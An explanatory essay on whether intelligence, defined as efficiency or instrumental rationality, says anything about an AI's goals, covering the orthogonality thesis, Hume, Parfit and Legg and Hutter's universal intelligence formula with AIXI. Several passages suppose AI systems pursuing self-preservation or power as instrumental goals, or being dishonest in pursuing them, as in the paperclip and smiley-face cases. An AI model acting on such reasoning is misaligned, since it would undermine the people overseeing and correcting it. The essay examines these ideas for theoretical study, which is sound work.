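# Defining intelligence as efficiency or instrumental rationality in arguments about AI goals

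## Whether intelligence tells us anything about an agent's goals

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a very intelligent machine would also have good goals. They disagree partly about machines and partly about what "intelligence" means. People who use the word to mean skill at getting things done will expect little morality from intelligence alone, while those who use it to mean everything that makes a person thoughtful may expect a good deal. The question matters in practice because it affects whether an engineer who knows only that an AI system is highly intelligent can expect it to behave morally, or must find out its goals separately.

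Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) argues that knowing how intelligent an agent is doesn't tell an engineer its goals, which she must find out separately. Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, was writing against a view he found surprisingly common, that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. One of his examples is A. Kornai, who builds on the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. If that holds for all agents, it holds for artificial ones, and the engineer need not worry. Armstrong opens with human cases that suggest otherwise. Among eminent scientists, he describes Darwin as very humanitarian and Newton as vindictive, and his short list of those who did real evil includes Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician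 who became a serial bomber. These few cases prove little, and Armstrong claims only that they "hint" at an answer.

### Agents, goals and expected utility

In this debate, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in ways that an observer can describe as pursuing goals. People are agents, and companies and some computer programs may be too. Armstrong admits that it is tricky to decide whether something has goals, so he settles for an informal test, in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a system ends up making ice cream wherever it begins, making ice cream is one of its goals. The test is loose, since a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point would pass it, but it can be applied without assuming anything about what goes on inside the system.

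An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps with a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This AI would have an instrumental reason to stay in working order, because it couldn't count if it broke down. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, help with almost any final goal. Armstrong puts the ability to cooperate with others in the same class, and notes that an agent that cooperates for this sort of reason will stop once cooperation no longer serves its purpose. Good behaviour can therefore come from a final goal that has nothing to do with being good, which is why the engineer's question is about final goals.

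Agents seldom know for certain what an action will lead to. Decision theorists handle this by calculating the action's expected utility. They multiply the value of each possible outcome to the agent by its probability, then add up the results. Suppose an agent directs a delivery van and assigns a value of 1 to each parcel delivered. The coast road gives a 90% chance of delivering 10 parcels and a 10% chance of delivering none. The mountain road gives a 50% chance of delivering 22 and a 50% chance of delivering none.

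- Coast road: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- Mountain road: 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 0 = 11

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the mountain road. A saboteur who values each delivered parcel at −1 would get an expected total of −9 on the coast road and −11 on the mountain road, and so takes the coast road. Both agents have the same information about the roads and do the same calculation. They differ only in the value they assign to a parcel, and expected utility maximisation does not determine what that value should be.

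Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, call this the maximising conception of rationality, on which the rational action is the one that best advances the agent's whole set of ends. They report that some philosophers doubt it, holding that a perfectly rational agent may settle for an outcome that is good enough or give extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes. On either view, a cautious dispatcher could reasonably send the van along the coast. The conception is also idealised because many agents, including humans and neural networks, have no clear and separate list of values to add up.

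### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, each point stands for a possible agent, and Bostrom claims that the graph has few empty regions.

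The orthogonality thesis has some exceptions. Bostrom allows that a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. Armstrong calls the thesis false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. He then defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

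Both versions concern which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and neither indicates which are likely. Armstrong points out that a particular team will build the first advanced AI systems with particular methods and aims, and that those methods will probably focus on a narrow part of the space of goals. The team may still fail to produce the goals it intends. Bostrom adds in a note that even people who knew how to build a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain of interest, might find it hard to give it the final goal they had chosen.

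If the thesis is true, an engineer cannot infer from a system's high intelligence alone that its goals are good. This does not imply that intelligent machines will be dangerous, and she may have other reasons to be confident in the system's goals, such as what she knows about how its makers built it.

### Choosing means and judging ends

Bostrom framed his thesis in terms of intelligence rather than "rationality" because some philosophers use the latter word for something more demanding than he had in mind. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means to given ends, whatever the ends are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It is rational for that person to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. The end need not be good. Kant compared a doctor who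 means to cure his patient with a poisoner who means to kill his victim, and each would make the same mistake if he failed to take the steps he believed necessary.

Philosophers disagree about whether reason can assess an agent's ends as well as the means to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. He ought to press it according to a desire-based theory of reasons, but presumably not according to a value-based theory, which holds that the ends a person has reason to pursue depend on what is valuable independently of his desires. Both sides can accept that the madman's planning is sound. Defenders of the value-based theory can still call him irrational, because their standard of rationality also assesses ends.

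David Hume made the best-known case for confining reason to means in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Reasoning tells us which causes have which effects, but that knowledge doesn't move us unless we already care about one of the effects. The impulse to act comes from this caring, which Hume called passion, and reason only directs it. Hume also argued that only something false can be contrary to reason, and that a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent anything and so cannot be false. On his view, a desire is open to criticism only when it rests on a mistaken belief or when the person picks means that will not work. He accepted the consequence that it is not against reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

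Writers on AI often call the view that reason only serves given ends "Humean", but Hume himself may have held a more radical view. On his account, the fault in an unreasonable action always lies in a false belief, never in the choice itself, and many interpreters conclude that he did not believe in practical reason at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a case from John Broome. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the window is his only way out, but he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, yet he is plainly failing to take the means to his end.

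Later Humeans allow some criticism of an agent's ends, but only on the basis of the agent's other ends. For example, someone who cares more about professional success than leisure may have to curb a taste for leisure. Opponents reply that this does not go far enough. As Wallace and Kiesewetter put the objection, it is hard to see how anyone could have a reason to take a step just because it is necessary for some end, unless that end is worth achieving.

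Bostrom tries to stay out of this dispute by using an example from Derek Parfit. Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures normally, except that he doesn't care about any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since for his purposes it is enough that such a man could be superb at prediction and planning. A reader who believes in objective reasons can therefore say that the sand-counting AI is not fully rational and still accept the orthogonality thesis, provided that "intelligence" means only instrumental skill.

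### What people mean by "intelligence"

In ordinary speech, "intelligence" covers more than planning. Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, describes an earlier study in which he and his colleagues asked laypeople and experts to rate how characteristic various behaviours were of an ideally intelligent person. The laypeople's ratings fell into three clusters: practical problem-solving, verbal ability, and social competence, which included accepting others for what they are and admitting mistakes. For the 1985 paper, professors of art, business, philosophy and physics and a small group of laypeople rated behaviours for intelligence, creativity and wisdom. In every group except the philosophers, intelligence and wisdom were more closely related to each other than either was to creativity. Calling someone intelligent therefore partly implies that she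 is sensible and easy to get along with. The respondents were American, and Sternberg warns that other cultures have quite different ideals of the intelligent person.

Psychologists who measure intelligence use the word more narrowly. They start from Charles Spearman's 1904 observation that scores on tests of different mental abilities correlate positively. People who do well with words, for example, tend also to do well with shapes. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) describes this as among the most consistently replicated findings in psychology. Spearman proposed that a common factor, now known as *g* or the general factor, underlies the pattern. It typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021).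 Researchers still disagree about whether *g* is a real attribute that causes the scores or only a statistical summary of them.

The usual reference for this conception is *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (1994), a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted for the *Wall Street Journal* during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. It adds that intelligence tests do not measure character or personality and are not intended to. The word "mainstream" somewhat overstated its support. Of the 131 academics Gottfredson invited to sign, 52 did, 48 declined and 31 did not answer in time, although only seven of those who declined did so because they thought the statement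 did not represent the mainstream. Mainstream scientists now reject its suggestion that genes may partly explain average differences between racial groups, but its definition of intelligence does not depend on that suggestion.

The statement reports that IQ has a modest but consistent relation to law-abidingness. This gives the engineer little support, because the finding is only about people. Bostrom pictures all human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. A correlation within that cluster is poor evidence about minds outside it, because an artificial mind there need not share any of the motives that humans have in common.

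*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) shows how widely usage varies. It lists some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from individual psychologists, and 18 from people working in AI. The psychologists' definitions differ widely. Edwin Boring identified intelligence with whatever intelligence tests measure. Cyril Burt called it a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral", whereas George Stoddard put "social value" among the marks of intelligent activity. The AI researchers' definitions are more alike. Ten of the 18 explicitly mention goals or ends, compared with a handful of the psychologists', and none of the ten requires the goals to be good. Legg and Hutter, themselves AI researchers, likewise conclude that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

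Armstrong objects that the word "intelligence", as generally used, "has too many connotations". He offers three substitutes: efficiency, instrumental rationality, or the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He and Bostrom want a morally neutral term for what a system can do. Legg and Hutter give a formula for success at achieving goals, while Pei Wang, whom Armstrong cites for the third substitute, makes limited knowledge and resources central. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon hold that general intelligence of the human kind includes reflection on one's goals, and they question whether the argument for AI risk uses the word in the same sense throughout. Other critics accept the narrow meaning but object that it makes the orthogonality thesis true by definition. Others doubt that ability and goals are as separable in trained AI systems as they are on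 Bostrom's graph.

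## Why Armstrong and Bostrom wanted a narrower word

The best reason for replacing "intelligence" is that the word can lead people to draw conclusions about a machine's goals from evidence about its performance. A team might test a system on planning, calculation and general knowledge, find that it does well, and call it intelligent. Someone who hears this may then expect the system to have good sense or decency, which the team didn't test, because those belong to the ordinary idea of an intelligent person. The listener may not notice this step because the same word covers both the tested abilities and these other qualities.

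Armstrong's substitutes make the step explicit. If the team reports that its system is highly efficient at a wide range of tasks, a listener who expects decency has to explain why efficiency would produce it. She may have a good answer, and the new wording doesn't rule it out. Armstrong kept "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence" in his own paper because they were well established, but he used them as synonyms for "artificial efficiency" and "superefficient algorithm". His criterion is whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations, whatever its inner workings.

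### What the ordinary word suggests about goals

Sternberg's surveys suggest that people expect good sense and social skill from anyone they call intelligent. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, suspect that the affect heuristic, a habit of judging things by how one feels about them, partly explains this. People feel warmly about intelligence and so assume that it comes with other good traits. Those traits vary between cultures. Chinese respondents tend to include modesty and perseverance, while African respondents emphasise social skill. A listener's picture of an intelligent machine may therefore depend on where she grew up, which has no bearing on the machine's goals.

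Experts can make the same inference. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall cited the link between IQ and law-abidingness as partial evidence that machines might be more moral than people. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that the link may depend on human brains and societies.

People also credit the intelligent with seeing moral truths that others miss, and conclude that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that cruelty is wrong. But a machine might see this without caring about it. Armstrong's definition allows for moral knowledge. A superhuman AI, as he defines it, would write the most successful novels and motivate employees better than anyone else, and it could hardly do either without predicting what people find cruel or unfair. A good con artist needs the same knowledge, so saying that an intelligent machine "would understand morality" doesn't establish that it would behave well.

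People easily picture an intelligent machine with human motives because the only highly intelligent beings they have met are human. Bostrom borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though a giant insect would find her attractive. Bostrom points out that even a real alien would have evolved, and would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring, but a machine need not care about any of them. He allows that a digital copy of a human mind might inherit the original's motives. An engineer could then reasonably expect human motives, but she would be inferring them from the system's origin rather than its intelligence.

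Muehlhauser and Helm hold that a machine could be very good at achieving its goals without being sentient, and without "understanding" in the sense of the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough for understanding. Assumptions about consciousness can mislead people about how such a machine would behave. They may suppose that a conscious machine would know what suffering is like and hesitate to cause it, or that a machine without consciousness can't really want anything and so can't be dangerous. Armstrong gives the example of a cruise missile. Nobody expects its trigger mechanism to block the detonation because people will die, and its lack of hostility towards them doesn't make it any safer.

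### Intelligence as a claim to rank

People also use the word "intelligence" to rank one another. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) treats intelligence as what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone courageous, for example, describes how she acts and praises her for it. Cave traces how the powerful have used claims about mental ability to justify their position.

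Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are born to rule and others to obey, depending on whether they possess reason. From the seventeenth century, Europeans adapted this argument to justify taking land from peoples they judged less intelligent. The English scientist Francis Galton tried to show in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people inherit mental ability, and he later coined the word "eugenics". Eugenicists made intelligence testing their main tool for deciding who should have children. During the First World War, psychologists in the movement tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races in a 1923 book. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to stricter immigration laws.

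Someone who inherits this way of thinking may trust a very intelligent machine to govern, because they believe the most able should be in charge. Cave draws attention to the opposite reaction. People who have absorbed the idea that the more intelligent naturally dominate the less intelligent will expect a superintelligent machine to enslave them. He thinks this may help explain why, as the researcher Kate Crawford observed, the loudest warnings about superintelligence came from affluent white men. Such men have long justified their position by their supposed intelligence, so they have the most to lose to a more intelligent machine.

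Cave offers this as a hypothesis and does not measure anyone's fears. A fear with a disreputable history can also be justified. Still, his account highlights how the connotations of "intelligence" can make AI seem more threatening as well as more trustworthy, which Armstrong does not mention. Calling a machine "efficient" does not obviously imply that it has a right to rule or wants to. Anyone who predicts that it would seize power then needs a separate argument, such as Armstrong's remark that accumulating power would help with almost any final goal.

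Praise for intelligence can also stretch the word. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer "is a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that this seems false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent. In that case it presumably includes compassion, and an intelligent machine would be compassionate by definition. Cave wants people to notice that the term contains an evaluation, but he does not want them to give it up, a suggestion he calls quixotic.

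### Armstrong's substitution test

Armstrong argues against the convergence thesis, the claim that all superintelligent AIs designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, by showing that how plausible it sounds depends on its wording. He thinks it sounds plausible that "all human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality", but it "seems ridiculous" that "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task". He also cites an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

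The comparison is less controlled than it looks. Armstrong replaces "rational beings" with "superefficient algorithms", but he also replaces "follow the same morality" with "accomplish the same task". Making one change at a time gives two further sentences:

- All human-designed rational beings would accomplish the same task.
- All human-designed superefficient algorithms would follow the same morality.

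The sentence about rational beings and tasks is ridiculous even without mentioning algorithms. A nurse and a bridge-builder can share a morality while doing different work, so someone who believes in a common morality has no reason to expect a common task. The sentence about algorithms and morality sounds odd but not absurd. As Armstrong intends, it makes the reader wonder why an algorithm would follow any morality. This gives his complaint about connotations some support, but much of the contrast's force comes from the switch from morality to tasks.

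The contrast also doesn't show which wording is right. A believer in convergence could favour her own side by saying that all minds that fully understand what matters would care about the same things, which also sounds plausible. Armstrong's wording makes it easy to forget that a machine might understand moral arguments, and hers makes it easy to forget that the machine might understand them without caring. To choose between the two descriptions, we would need facts about such machines or an argument about what understanding involves.

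The question about the chess computer has a similar limit. A chess program has no information about hungry people, whereas believers in convergence are talking about machines with general abilities. Armstrong expects a human-level AI to argue about religion and politics about as well as ordinary people do. A fairer question is how well a machine would have to understand hunger before it started feeding the hungry. It may be that no amount of understanding would be enough, but this is less obvious than it is for a chess program.

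Armstrong has other arguments that do not depend on how a sentence sounds. One concerns oracles, his term for superintelligent AIs that accurately answer questions about the world. If someone connected an oracle to a human-level AI with some arbitrary goal, the human-level AI could ask what each available action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. A believer in convergence has to explain why this would fail, and in particular why only agents with certain goals could have the ability to predict consequences. She might reply that no machine could predict so well without acquiring goals of its own, and that these would interfere. That would be a claim about how machines work, and it would be the same claim whether she called the machine intelligent or efficient.

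### Why Bostrom avoided "rationality"

Bostrom avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers also apply it to an agent's ends. This lets him say that Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays may be intelligent, without deciding whether he is irrational.

Suppose the man needs an operation. The clinic offers him Monday with an anaesthetic, which will leave him slightly sore, or Tuesday without one. He books Tuesday. In Parfit's description, he minds pain as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives, so a good planner in his position would foresee that he will want to walk out. He might pay in advance, or ask a friend to make sure he stays. An observer who knows about his strange preference and his skill at planning can predict all of this without deciding whether the preference is irrational.

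Bostrom argues that intelligence in the narrow sense is the most relevant concept for someone "trying to figure out what different kinds of systems would do". He accepts that it can matter whether a system's behaviour is rational or morally justified, but he worries that people who focus on those questions may overlook the possibility of a system that fails by such standards but is still very powerful.

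He treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would be moved to act on them, an agent might be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

Knowing that an agent plans well does not help an observer predict much unless she also knows what it wants. Bostrom describes several ways to find out. She might know which goal the designers intended and have reason to think they succeeded, or know that the system began as a copy of a human mind. Failing that, she can work out which instrumental goals would help with almost any final goal. Bostrom expects this last method to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise what would help them.

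The argument from prediction has a gap. If great skill at planning always brought some moral understanding, and moral understanding always brought some motivation, an observer who considered only the planning would predict wrongly. Bostrom argues that an agent could have the skill without the understanding or the motivation. This is enough for a thesis about possible agents, but it does not establish how often the machines that people actually build would be like this.

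### "Superoptimizer" and "optimization process"

Other writers looked for a new name for the machine. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) warned about "misleading terminology". He still called the machine he hoped to build an artificial intelligence, but said it would be more accurate to call it a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process". An optimisation process is anything that steers the world towards outcomes that rank highly by some standard. This can include natural selection, which is neither wise nor conscious. Yudkowsky later proposed a way to measure how much steering such a process does.

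One of his examples shows why he might have wanted the phrase. An AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A reader who thinks of the machine as intelligent will probably object that nothing intelligent would do anything so stupid. The objection is weaker against an optimisation process, because the tiny faces may satisfy the standard it acquired in training. The people who trained it made the mistake, and the process has no reason of its own to correct it.

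Muehlhauser and Helm replaced "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", which they define as a machine that is very capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. They then list traits that the new name does not imply. If such a machine aims to maximise the number of paperclips, its ability gives no reason to expect that it will be honest while it does so, decide at some point that it has made enough, or be persuaded to stop by a moral argument.

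### Whether the new words are neutral

The words "efficient" and "optimiser" have connotations that don't follow from the definitions. "Efficient" can suggest someone who lets nothing stand in their way, "optimiser" suggests a machine that maximises a single quantity, and both suggest large effects on the outside world. But an agent can have many final goals, and some of them can limit what it does in pursuit of the others. Its main goal might even be to leave the world as it would have been without it, in which case a more capable agent would leave fewer traces.

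Yudkowsky called his own proposal "Friendly". He wanted the machine to act on what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He also wanted the procedure for working this out to be able to rewrite or replace itself, so his proposal does not fit the picture of a ruthless machine with one fixed aim. Bostrom rejected the word "drives", which made machines sound too much like animals. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had used it for tendencies that he expected in all advanced AI systems, such as self-preservation. Bostrom objected that a drive sounds like an urge that a person has to resist. He pointed out that people fill in tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would normally say that they have a drive to do it.

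A critic can also complain that replacing "intelligent" with "optimiser" shifts the burden of proof without any new evidence about machines. The ordinary use of "intelligent" supports people who expect advanced machines to be decent, so anyone who doubts this has to explain why. After the replacement, the people who expect decency have to defend their view instead. The critic has some reason to be suspicious, because Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Helm all thought that advanced AI could be disastrous.

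She can also point to places where the new words led writers to claim more than their definitions allow. Soon after introducing "superoptimizer", Muehlhauser and Helm compare such a machine to a golem, a creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told, with unintended results. They write that common sense "will not" mediate the machine's pursuit of its goals. Their reason is that common sense is "not necessarily present" in an artificial mind, but this supports only the claim that it might be absent. An earlier wording of Davis's *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, a wiki entry on Yudkowsky's phrase, also claimed too much. It said that an AI without human traits or sentience "is simply" a very powerful device that can drastically affect the future. The later wording, that it "could theoretically still be" one, claims only that this is possible.

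The alignment researcher Alex Turner extends the complaint to much of the field's technical vocabulary. In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner (2024) lists terms that he thinks distort researchers' thinking, including "agent", "utility", "optimal" and "optimization pressure". "Agent" suggests a will, though researchers may apply it to a system only because they trained it with a certain family of methods. Turner estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to word games of this kind. He quotes an old memo by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who mocked programmers for naming a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and so assuming what they had to prove. McDermott advised them to call it G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implemented some part of understanding.

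McDermott's advice also gives the best reply to the complaint about the burden of proof. Suppose everyone calls the machine G0034 and agrees only that it achieves its goals in a wide range of situations. It does not follow that G0034 is kind, or that it will turn the world into paperclips. Someone who expects kindness has to argue that so much ability would bring good goals with it, while someone who expects disaster has to argue that G0034 is likely to have bad goals, that it will be in a position to act on them, and that nothing else it wants will hold it back. Armstrong's advice to the engineer still applies under the new name, because he tells her only that she must find out the machine's goals separately.

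Changing the name can also help test particular arguments. A commenter on Turner's post proposed that if loaded terms have led someone to a false conclusion, a critic should be able to expose the faulty step by restating the argument in plainer terms. Armstrong's argument about oracles is largely unchanged when restated this way, but his pair of sentences loses its effect because that depends on the original wording.

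Using the name G0034 still means assuming that the machine has goals, as Armstrong acknowledges. Yet he defines a human-level AI by its tasks, as one that can accomplish any task at least as well as an average human. A system could meet that standard by doing whatever people asked of it, with no lasting goal of its own. Someone who expects advanced AI to be like this can accept the whole case against "intelligence" and still object to "optimiser". The best of Armstrong's three substitutes for her would be the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources, since the problems can be other people's.

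## Intelligence as success at goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula that gives every agent a single score, which is the best-known formal definition of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts the informal definition among those closest to consensus, and Müller and Cannon use it in their critique of the argument for AI risk. The informal definition does not specify whose goals count. In the formula, the agent's environment sets the problems and determines how the results are scored, so an agent with goals of its own may get a low score however capable it is.

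### The formula step by step

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the agent's situation is. The agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. If she is right, she keeps both coins. Her guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and her winnings are the reward. With fair coins she should always guess one head, which comes up half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player will eventually notice and change her guess.

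Legg and Hutter use rewards because they want to test agents that may not understand instructions. An experimenter cannot explain a task to a rat, but she can feed it when it does the right thing. They acknowledge that such a test does not separate the ability to solve the task from the ability to work out what the task is.

Legg and Hutter use π for the agent, which they treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. They use μ for the environment, a similar rule for the agent's next perception. The agent's internal workings do not matter to the definition.

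V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to about 900. To avoid choosing how much early rewards should count, Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then sets its own balance between early and late rewards.

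K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a reference machine. A reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop, whereas no short program can print a long random string. Complexity is different from difficulty, because an environment with an intricate structure can still be easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

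There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter cannot count them all equally. They give each one a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of the environment's complexity, K(μ). They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58, which would be wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want agents that make the simpler guess to do better on average.

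The score, or universal intelligence, of agent π is Υ(π), where Υ is the Greek capital upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbol Σ means that we multiply each environment's weight by the expected reward in it and add up the results. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards stay within the limit. For example, suppose there were only three environments.

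| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Third | 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

- Agent A: 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.2625
- Agent B: 0.125 + 0.0875 + 0.05625 = 0.26875

B narrowly wins. A is much better in the simplest environment, but B's lead in the other two just makes up for it.

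A specialist scores badly when the full range of environments counts. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

The score also depends on expected success, which may differ from actual success. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be saying "yes" every time, but the man shoots anyone who says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive by luck, but his way of playing would earn him less over the whole range of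 environments.

### AIXI

Legg and Hutter derived their measure from AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts with a degree of belief in every environment that a computer could simulate, using the same weights as the formula, so an environment two bits simpler than another starts out four times as credible. After each perception, it raises its belief in the environments that made the perception likely and lowers its belief in the others. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, as the van dispatcher did when choosing between two roads, but it calculates that expectation over every possible future in all of these environments.

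Nobody could build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Even if one could, the calculation over possible futures would be too long to carry out. Theorists use AIXI as an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum of Legg and Hutter's score, with AIXI as the endpoint, but it treats the score as a rough guide and sets no exact thresholds. Armstrong also appeals to AIXI in defending the orthogonality thesis.

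### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on the choice of reference machine, which has nothing to do with the agents. If we switch to a machine that can describe the first environment in one bit instead of two and leaves the other complexities unchanged, the first environment's weight rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

- Agent A: 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.4875
- Agent B: 0.25 + 0.0875 + 0.05625 = 0.39375

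A is now clearly ahead, although both agents behave exactly as before.

Complexity theorists usually worry little about the choice of machine because any such machine can imitate any other with a suitable translation program. The complexities on two machines therefore never differ by more than the length of a translator, which limits how much a score can change. In the example, no complexity changed by more than one bit, so no score could more than double or halve. But B's lead was small, and a change of less than a factor of two reversed the order. With a 10-bit translator, scores could change by a factor of up to 1,024, which barely restricts numbers between 0 and 1.

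Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large if the choice of machine is unrestricted. For any agent that a computer could run, some choice of machine puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum, even if the agent never does anything. For any version of AIXI, some choice of machine gives it a score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1.

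The proof starts with AIXI's first action. One possible environment gives no reward forever if an agent starts with that action and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. Leike and Hutter call these outcomes hell and heaven. The proof gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the remaining 0.1% among all environments in their original proportions. Every environment still has some weight, which is all the theory requires. But AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

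A bad machine can also make AIXI behave foolishly, because AIXI takes its initial beliefs from the weights. Leike and Hutter pick an arbitrary policy and construct an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, then sends the agent to hell. If AIXI starts out believing strongly enough in this environment, it will follow the policy as long as it expects to earn more than some tiny amount by doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because an agent that always follows the policy sees the same things whether or not the hell exists. For example, the policy might predict only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly. AIXI would then be right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. In the game with the $10 notes, AIXI might start out convinced that the first "yes" is fatal, refuse all twenty notes and never find out that it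 could have had the money.

Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind these results as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. Requiring short translators to and from a standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard, and it may not exclude the bad cases. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, a machine that deters AIXI from departing from a policy can need as few as 10 bits to imitate the original machine. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the policy, and the description is short for a policy such as "do nothing". Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by weighting all machines according to how easily they imitate one another, but the stable set of weights he was looking for does not exist.

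Leike and Hutter show that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, so this standard can't be used to rank agents without weighting the environments. If one agent does better in some environment, there is a second environment that matches the first until the two agents act differently, and from then on rewards only the other agent. Any overall ranking therefore has to trade success in some environments against failure in others. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies this as a substantive assumption, since adding up weighted scores implies that the environments are comparable. Someone who rejects it can say that agent A is better at one thing and agent B at two others, and that there is no further fact about which is more intelligent.

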